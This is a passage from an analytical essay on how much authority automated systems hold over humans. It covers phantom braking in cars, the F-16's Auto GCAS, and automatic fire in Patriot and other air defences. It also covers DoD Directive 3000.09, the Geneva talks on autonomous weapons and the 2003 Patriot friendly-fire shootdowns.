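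Researchers often use how many times cars are hit from behind to estimate how much they are driven, assuming AEB doesn't affect how often this happens. If AEB makes these crashes more common, the method exaggerates its benefit. Cicchino's 2017 estimate avoids this problem by using years of insurance cover instead.

All these results describe cars built before FMVSS 127 takes effect, many of which brake later and more gently than it requires. Harris and colleagues cite NHTSA's forecast that the standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The forecast depends on test results and injury curves; there are almost no crash records of cars that meet the standard. The measured halving is strong evidence that automatic braking works, but provides little evidence on whether braking earlier, at higher speeds, will work as well.

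### Braking for nothing

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" for a false intervention by automatic emergency braking (AEB). In a case raised by a deputy in France's Assemblée nationale, a woman's car went from 130 km/h to a standstill on the A40 motorway in April 2025, and the vehicle behind ran into it.

Even braking at 9 m/s², a car takes four seconds and more than 70 metres to stop from 130 km/h. A momentary sensor error would not be enough to stop it. Either the false obstacle persisted for most of that time or the software kept braking after it had disappeared. A driver would also have time to press the accelerator hard, but few people would think to do that in a car making an emergency stop.

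Other French drivers report similar stops. In The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'*, the owner of a car delivered in March 2026 described two full stops on motorways. J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"* reports that the government began technical investigations in August 2025 and later published an online questionnaire to help it find recurring faults. The form, the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, asks drivers for their car's make and model.

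American regulators have dealt with false braking through recalls and defect investigations. Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars in 2019 because a software fault could make them detect obstacles that were not there. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 after an update caused false warnings and braking. NHTSA began investigating complaints of false braking in Honda's Accord and CR-V in 2022, and in 2024 it expanded the investigation to about three million cars.

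These numbers don't show how often false stops occur. The French deputy cites more than 1,600 American complaints about models totaling one million vehicles, or about one complaint for every 600 vehicles. But most drivers who experience a false stop probably never report it, and some who do report one may have missed the hazard that the car detected.

That second possibility is hard to confirm or rule out, even with the car's own data. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) explain that an engineer can simulate the same scene with and without braking to see whether a crash follows. On a real road, braking changes the scene, so the engineer can't make that comparison. If the car ahead then turns off, the braking looks unnecessary, though there might have been a collision without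 it. They propose a way to classify such events, because a manufacturer needs to tell false interventions from justified ones to measure how well its system works.

The carmakers and NHTSA also disagree about who should bear the risk of false braking. The Alliance argued that it would be unfair for the agency to demand more sensitive systems and then order recalls when they brake without cause. NHTSA replied that the standard does not require any car to brake for a false obstacle, and that good intentions do not protect a manufacturer from a recall. It prefers to judge such faults case by case, because no set of track tests could cover all the situations that cause them. Its two tests, in which a car drives over a steel plate and between parked cars, cover only common situations. NHTSA is probably right that investigations suit rare and varied faults better than tests do, but investigations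 begin after drivers have been frightened or hurt.

The UN rules may change as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records a UN meeting in September 2025 at which France asked for improvements, citing hundreds of reports to its regulator and a fatal crash in Paris. The carmakers' international federation replied that a driver can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. It also questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of the Paris crash, since the car had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city. In January 2026 Germany and Japan proposed a group to revise Regulation 152, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026) lists the proposal as approved.

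According to the regulation's introduction, false alarms should not be so frequent that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. A ban on off switches, like the American one, stops drivers from doing this, but they still experience the false braking.

### Auto GCAS: acting after the pilot should have

Fighter pilots can switch off a system that annoys them, and they have more reason to do so than drivers because they deliberately fly close to the ground. The US Air Force therefore needed an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that pilots would leave on. It began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. According to Lockheed Martin, which builds both aircraft, collisions with the ground had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Many of those pilots were disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

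The system works in a loop:

1. It locates the aircraft on a stored map of terrain heights.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g from that instant.
3. It compares that path with the terrain below, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path still clears the terrain, it does nothing and repeats the calculation.
5. When the path is about to touch the margin, it flies the recovery, then hands the aircraft back.

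In a 50-degree dive at 600 knots, a 5 g pull-out takes nearly 3,000 feet of altitude, and each second of delay adds almost 800 more. A warning at a fixed height would therefore come too late in a steep dive and far too often in low, level flight.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart et al., 2011) describes three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The first rule keeps the system from acting when there is reason to doubt its data, even though the aircraft might then hit the ground. The second keeps it from interrupting any manoeuvre that a competent pilot would fly deliberately, so it acts only when a pilot who was going to recover would already have begun.

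The priorities in MCAS's design were closer to the reverse. An Auto GCAS pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick, or prevent one by holding the switch down. The pilot therefore keeps final authority, even though the system is mainly meant to save pilots who cannot exercise it.

During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at more than 8 g. His F-16 rolled over and dived at more than 600 knots with its afterburner lit. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student came round during the recovery. Because he was unconscious when the recovery began, a system that relied on a warning or needed his consent would not have saved him.

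By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Such counts can be too high, because some pilots might have recovered on their own. This is less of a concern than it is with car braking, since the system waits until a pilot has almost no time left to react. The count also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and times it acted when it should not have.

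The second rule seems to matter a lot to pilots' acceptance. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on the near absence of nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that let them see the system work. These pilots knew the system well, so their trust may not carry over to every squadron.

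Car braking cannot simply copy this timing. When an F-16 is diving at flat ground, the automatic pull-up is close to the pilot's own best escape, so the system can wait until the last moment and leave the pilot almost every useful option. At 100 km/h, a driver can still swerve around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. If AEB waited until the driver could no longer swerve, it would brake too late to avoid a collision. Terrain is also fixed, whereas the car in front may speed up, turn off or brake harder. Designers of car systems therefore have to choose between braking when some capable drivers don't need help and hitting some obstacles, a choice that the designers of Auto GCAS largely avoid.

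### Warn, resist or take over: experiments with drivers

A car that could steer as well as brake would be closer to the F-16's position. Itoh, Horikome and Inagaki (2013) tested such a car in a driving simulator in *Effectiveness and Driver Acceptance of a Semi-Autonomous Forward Obstacle Collision Avoidance System*. It steered round an obstacle by itself, but only after the driver had pressed the brake. Pressing the brake, the driver's most natural reaction, thus served as consent to a manoeuvre that braking alone could not achieve. The system made emergencies safer, and drivers found it acceptable. It does not help a driver who never brakes, so the car would also need ordinary AEB.

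Most of this group's experiments concern drivers who are about to do something dangerous. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) used a moving-base simulator to compare driving with no help, with an audible warning, and with a car that took safety action itself. Both the warning and the automatic action prevented accidents. Drivers' acceptance depended on the situation, and they accepted a car that acted unasked as long as its actions did not surprise them.

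*Design and Evaluation of Steering Protection for Avoiding Collisions During a Lane Change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2014) studied steering that opposes a driver who starts to move towards a vehicle in the blind spot. In the soft version, the wheel becomes harder to turn. In the hard version, the car does not enter the occupied lane even if the driver turns the wheel.

| What the car does | What a driver who has missed the other vehicle must do | Main risk |
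|---|---|---|
| Warns | Hear the warning, understand it and steer back | The driver reacts too late |
| Resists | Treat the heavy wheel as a reason to stop turning | The driver pushes harder |
| Blocks or takes over | Nothing | The car is wrong and the driver cannot correct it |

The soft version depends on the driver understanding why the wheel resists. A driver who has checked the mirror and seen an empty lane may mistake the resistance for a fault and push against it. Boeing's soft limits have the same weakness, but the driver has less time to work out what is happening. The hard version prevents the collision even if the driver doesn't understand the resistance, but it will look better in a simulator whose sensors are always right than it would on a real road, where it would sometimes block a move into an empty lane.

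In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) tested a system that changed how much control it took according to the risk. It might guide the driver through the wheel in one dangerous lane change and steer the car itself in another. The 42 participants drove in a simulator in four stages over a month, first without help, then with the system, then with more practice and training.

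Collisions fell significantly as soon as the drivers had the system. Their trust in it, understanding of it and driving improved further only with practice and training. The same people drove in every stage, starting without the system, so some of the fall in collisions may have come from learning to expect a hazard. The order of the drives less easily explains the delay in understanding. That delay matters more for cars than for aircraft, because F-16 pilots train with Auto GCAS before relying on it, whereas most car owners first learn how their automatic braking behaves when it activates.

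## How air-defence systems fire automatically, and the rules that allow it

Air-defence crews can have as little time to react as a driver about to hit an obstacle, so designers have given both machines that can act by themselves. A car can usually drive on after braking unnecessarily, but an interceptor that hits the wrong aircraft is likely to kill the people aboard.

### From radar track to missile

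A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Hawley divides an engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In more detail, the steps are roughly these:

1. **Detection.** The radar finds an object and begins to track it.
2. **Classification.** The computer works out what kind of object it is. Patriot can engage aircraft, drones, cruise missiles, short-range ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal.
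3. **Identification.** The system and its crew establish whose object it is. The crew may know things the radar cannot detect, such as where friendly aircraft are due to fly.
4. **Decision.** The crew or the computer settles whether the object is a valid target under the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a unit may fire.
5. **Launch.** The interceptor flies towards the target. The PAC-3 version turns on its own seeker as it gets close and destroys the target by hitting it.
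6. **Abort.** The operator can still cancel the shot while the interceptor is in flight.

After the third step, the computer waits for approval in semi-automatic mode but launches by itself in automatic mode. An operator can prevent the shot in either mode, but if a distracted or confused crew does nothing, the system fires only in automatic mode.

The choice of mode therefore changes how much harm a classification error can do. In semi-automatic mode, a wrong label is bad advice to the operator, who may well accept it because of automation bias. In automatic mode, the system launches a missile at the mislabelled target unless someone spots the mistake in time. Aborting the interceptor in flight is a weak safeguard, because the operator may have only a few seconds to realise that the target is wrong.

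### The mode's origin in Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once Safeguard's operators had permission to begin, the computer carried out most of the engagement. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space". Few friendly or civilian aircraft could be mistaken for a warhead at that altitude, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a very high risk of error.

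Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and other objects that a radar can confuse. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Such cases need a person, but the logic had few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence an engagement without stopping it. Examples would be a prompt to confirm a doubtful classification, or a way to hold fire on one track while the system engages the rest. Safeguard had little need for such points, and the Army reused its logic in Patriot without thinking hard enough about the differences.

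The account of the mode's origin relies on one engineer's answer, but it is consistent with how the mode behaves and with the Army's early caution. Some officers wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot, but early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that it was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode. Patriot had it because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

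This changed after the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to approve each step. But he criticises the Army for relying more on automatic mode after the war while cutting both the training and the experience of its crews. The Army was pleased with Patriot, even though crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks. After Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

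### Aegis, Phalanx and rocket defence

Other defences also fire automatically, at different ranges and at different kinds of target.

| System | What it may fire at automatically | Who enables the mode | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, on land | Tracks it classifies as threats, mainly ballistic missiles | The crew, under orders from higher headquarters | The operator, before launch or in flight |
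| Aegis, on warships | Aircraft and missiles that match criteria the crew has entered | The crew, on the captain's authority | The crew, by inhibiting fire |
| Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch gun | Fast objects closing on the ship at short range | The crew, on the captain's authority | The crew, by ordering it to hold fire, if there is time |
| Land-based Phalanx guns | Rockets, shells and mortar bombs heading for a base | The base's air-defence crew | The crew, which may also have to clear each shot |

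Phalanx has the simplest criteria. It uses its own radar to measure whether an object is approaching, whether its speed falls within set limits and whether it could hit the ship. It does not check whether the object is friendly. These criteria are good enough at the gun's firing range because very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres per second. They would be far too crude for Patriot or Aegis, whose missiles can reach aircraft tens of kilometres away.

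Rocket defence has a different advantage because a mortar bomb follows a predictable arc and carries nobody. The main danger of firing by mistake is therefore to aircraft and people near the line of fire. Commanders can reduce that danger by keeping friendly aircraft out of the gun's field of fire.

Aegis and Patriot are more alike, and differ mostly in how the Navy and the Army use them. CSET describes the Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human. It attributes this to doctrine, training and certification, and finds that organisations can use similar technology very differently. Trusting people more doesn't guarantee safety, since bias against the automation caused harm in CSET's Aegis case.

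### How many seconds there are

A radar 16 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying 4 metres above the waves until it is about 25 km away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. From that distance, a missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, arrives in 83 seconds, and one travelling at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, arrives in 29 seconds.

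The crew cannot use all of that time. The radar needs several seconds to establish a track, the interceptor needs time to fly out, and it has to hit the missile some distance from the thing it is protecting. The time left for a decision is

(D − r)/v − r/u − p

where D is the distance at which the radar first detects the missile, r is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed and p is the time needed for tracking and processing. The table takes r as 5 km, u as 1,000 m/s and p as 5 seconds. These three values are only illustrative.

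| Missile | Time to impact | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, first seen at 25 km | 83 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 850 m/s, first seen at 25 km | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 300 m/s, first seen at 15 km | 50 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 850 m/s, first seen at 15 km | 18 seconds | 2 seconds |

The faster missile is less than three times as fast as the slower one, but when detected at 25 km it leaves less than a quarter as much time to decide, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take just as long in both cases. If the faster missile is detected at 15 km instead, almost none of that time remains. A ship's Phalanx has even less time. If it opens fire at 2 km, the slower missile is about seven seconds from impact and the faster one about two.

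Large attacks make this worse. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge each missile can approve five shots in 57 seconds, but only one in 14 seconds. If twenty missiles arrived together, the operator could not judge each one in time at either speed. The operator could approve shots at the whole group at once, but that is close to automatic fire.

Human veto doesn't give the operator any more time to think, and may give less, because a system that fires as soon as it has a target ready will not wait the full 57 seconds. The defence still works when the operator cannot keep up, but mistaken firings also go ahead unless the operator stops them in time.

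The same arithmetic is an argument against automatic fire at most aircraft. A radar may detect a jet flying at 250 m/s at high altitude from 100 km away, nearly seven minutes before it arrives, which gives a crew time to make several checks. The figures therefore support Hawley's distinction between ballistic missiles in large numbers, which call for automatic mode, and conventional aircraft, which call for a person's approval. The difficult case is when the computer has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, because the crew then appears to have far less time than it really has.

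Moving the decision to a more senior person also uses up seconds. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, and says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at those units, so the rule's effect on their defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

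### Decisions made in advance

Automatic fire rarely involves a conflict like the one between the captain and the flight computers over the Hudson. The crew has turned the mode on and nobody has ordered a hold, so the system launches as the crew set it to. If an operator objects in time, the system stops.

People make the important choices in advance by setting the mode, the area to defend and the kinds of target the system may engage. The machine then applies those choices to objects that no person has judged individually. This still transfers authority to the machine, because approving a rule does not mean approving every shot it produces. For example, someone who sets a system to fire at ballistic missiles has not agreed to fire at a friendly jet that the radar has mislabelled.

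The more time passes between the choice and the shot, the more can change. An airliner may divert around a storm, or a damaged friendly aircraft may return by an unplanned route with its radio dead. People can also forget what they have set, or never know what a neighbouring unit has set, which is how an order to ready launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Such a rule is safest when it covers a short period and a small area, and everyone in the chain of command knows it is in force.

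The choice of how much to delegate is often separate from what the equipment can do. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole attack by itself. The company markets it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack, so users require human consent for a weapon that could operate with only a human veto.

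### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, the phrase means that a person must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon may then operate autonomously, without manual control or a human in the loop. Turning on Patriot's automatic mode after assessing the situation could therefore satisfy the requirement, even if nobody looks at the individual target.

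Tan reports that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. They had a point, since the right amount for a gun shooting at mortar bombs is clearly wrong for a missile that might hit an airliner. But a standard that changes with the setting is hard to enforce. Hawley writes that for about 20 years air-defence systems had to operate under an older standard, "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems.

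The directive's definitions are more precise, and they depend on who selects the target.

| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | Closest arrangement of authority | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Human consent, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The machine, while a person can intervene | Human veto, as in Patriot's automatic mode | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
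| Autonomous, without supervision | The machine | Neither | Required, except for some non-lethal uses |

Under the directive, a system still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group must be a particular one, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class of targets or a model of aircraft. A crew that sets Patriot to fire at any ballistic missile has therefore not selected its targets in the directive's sense, so the weapon is autonomous in that mode, though not by Hawley's stricter definition.

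Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and the weapons need a second approval before they enter service. Supervised air-defence systems can skip both approvals under an exemption for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These are attacks that leave very little time to respond or that arrive in overwhelming numbers. To qualify, an operator must supervise the system, and it must select and engage only "materiel targets" while protecting an installation with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard. Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

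The exemption covers only one review, so the Pentagon must still test the systems realistically and train their operators. The controls must make clear which actions the system will take and which the operator must take. A system must also be able to finish its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended or, if it can't, break off or ask the operator for more input. That last condition is probably the directive's most useful safeguard for automatic fire, because it limits how long a decision made in advance stays in force.

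This exemption is limited to materiel, so a system operating under it isn't allowed to select individual soldiers as targets. But in military usage materiel includes aircraft and ships, so the limit doesn't appear to exclude an aircraft with a crew. Aircrew therefore depend mainly on correct classification and identification for protection.

The directive also allows some risk of error. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and states that this does not mean keeping risk as low as possible by never firing. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

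American policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although people sometimes describe the directive as a ban. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive weapons of this kind, and knows of no reports to the contrary. Both can be true, because the policy can allow a weapon that passes a review, even if no such weapon is publicly known to have passed.

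### The order to revise the directive

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

The order gives little indication of what will change. Its general aim is faster adoption of AI, and it calls for systems that respect the chain of command. It contains neither the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor the exemption for supervised defence. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. That definition fits human veto better than human consent, though it was written for all national security AI,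 not specifically for air defence.

The annual review may matter as much as the first update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version. Frequent revision would let the rules keep up with the technology, but it could also make them easier to loosen gradually.

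Tan wants the update to clarify what counts as a specific target group. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter to hide before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The same problem can arise in air defence when an enemy flight splits up and mixes with other aircraft.

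Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon in a letter how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy might manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. Automatic air defence is an obvious target, because an enemy who learns the criteria for firing can try to make a harmless aircraft meet them. A person who approves each shot can also be fooled, but may notice that something doesn't fit.

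Congress may also change the rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive, taking into account many of the issues in the more detailed Senate version. As of July, it was unclear whether Congress would pass either set of rules.

### The Geneva talks

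No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. The group's 2019 guiding principles state that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". By 2025 the group's draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

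That phrase combines two positions. The American directive uses "judgement", which a commander can exercise before the weapon is activated. Many other governments and the Red Cross prefer "control", which suggests something that continues while the weapon is operating. An air-defence crew that enables automatic fire for a good reason, watches it and can stop it could claim to have both. Whether it does would depend on the meaning of "context-appropriate", which is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the directive.

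The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin this year, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The legal news service Jurist adds that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

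The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. A campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The result does not require any state to do anything differently, and by that test the Red Cross has the better case.

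A treaty might change air defence less than one would expect from the argument in Geneva. The Red Cross's 2021 proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. It would limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use for other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. A Phalanx gun defending a warship at sea could probably meet those conditions, but Patriot in automatic mode near busy air routes would have more trouble, mainly because of the other aircraft there.

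## Friendly aircraft shot down, with and without automatic fire

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly everything flying near a Patriot battery was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. In the same period, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A person probably approved the first shot, and the second was automatic.

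### The Tornado: a wrong label and no reply

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on a radar, coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry. The board found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. A jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

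The crew checked the label by sending the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly transponder answers with a code, but they received no answer. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply can mean either an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

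The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) points out that the crew depended on a single means of identification, which failed.

The ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", but it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired automatically. It does not name the firing mode. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) says that the battery was in a mode requiring human approval and that the operator accepted the computer's label and authorised the shot. That fits the British account, in which the crew had about a minute to decide and then launched the missile. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq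 "largely automatic", but it was describing the whole deployment. The Tornado was therefore probably shot down because a person mistakenly approved the launch.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, gives a longer time of three minutes, from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. That includes the missile's flight, and the two figures may start from different moments. Either way, waiting would probably have helped. The RAF board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known this, and if the classification had been right, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

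The crew also had a recent reason to trust the system. FlightGlobal reports that the same battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. It also reports that the battery's "newly trained" operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The RAF board called the crew fully trained, but said their training had covered generic threats and not how to spot a false alarm.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the firing rules and the planning of air routes. The longer list is more useful because a working transponder would have saved this Tornado, but the broad criteria could still have endangered other aircraft with faulty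 transponders.

### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

The standby order that commanders gave after the Tornado's loss was an improvised way to require human consent. It had a serious weakness, because making a launcher ready also gave consent to any automatic engagement already waiting.

In this way, Patriot fired at a false missile track on 2 April and hit the US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley says that the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

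The false track probably came from other Patriot radars. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If it picks up a neighbouring radar's pulse instead, it can get the distance wrong. A timing error of 100 microseconds shifts the calculated distance by 15 km, and a series of such errors can look like something moving very fast. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, proposed this explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In the same article, John Pike, a defence analyst, says that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that the false tracks appeared when neighbouring radars followed the same aircraft. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, Patriot then responded to false data as it was designed to.

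The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch of two interceptors.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If radar echoes from the F/A-18 produced the false track, both descriptions of it are partly right. An order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire, so a short summary could easily record it as one. Postol also says two of the missiles that hit friendly aircraft had changed course sharply to reach them, which suggests the track was some distance from the jet. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains more, but it isn't certain. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little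 data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 failures.

According to the Central Command summary, the second battery's report made the operators more confident in their mistaken belief that the missile was real. But the two batteries had the same kind of radar and may have been interfering with each other, so the second report was not independent confirmation. Similarly, Lufthansa 1829's computers accepted the readings from two frozen sensors because the readings agreed.

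The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the feature. If it had existed in April 2003, the battalion could have prepared its launchers without authorising a shot. An operator might still have approved the shot, since everyone involved seems to have believed the missile was real.

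### Crews trained to trust the system

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the invasion, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this 18% rate unacceptable. Ding gives 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements, but in the third an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Patriot did not fire in that case, so two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot fired on friendly aircraft.

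Hawley led the study of the shootdowns that the Army Research Laboratory began in 2004. His diagnosis starts with the designers, who had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures.

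Training made matters worse. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised drills until they could perform them smoothly, which convinced them and their commanders that they were ready for combat, but they had much less practice at judging doubtful tracks. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

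Hawley therefore argues that a system with an ill-trained crew is automatic in practice. The shooting down of the Tornado is the best example. If an operator approves whatever the computer recommends, requiring human consent only delays the shot by a few seconds.

Hawley probably overstates how much training could have helped in that case, because expertise helps most when a crew can find more evidence. A more expert crew might have known that a descending jet could look like an anti-radiation missile, and might have waited. But they would still have had no transponder reply from the jet, a poor link to headquarters and about a minute to decide.

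Experts disagree about whether such accidents can be prevented. Scharre applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee. Ding objects that the Army knew about many of the problems beforehand. Crews and pilots had seen the identification equipment perform badly in exercises, and pilots feared flying near Patriot because its radars so often locked on to them. He blames a development process in which operators were consulted only when it was too late to change the design.

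Ding explains the Tornado shootdown better than Perrow does, because nearly every weakness that contributed to it could have been found beforehand. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, because it required an unexpected interaction between radars, a recent change in procedure and a misunderstood order. Even in that case, a clear display of the firing mode might have prevented the shot.

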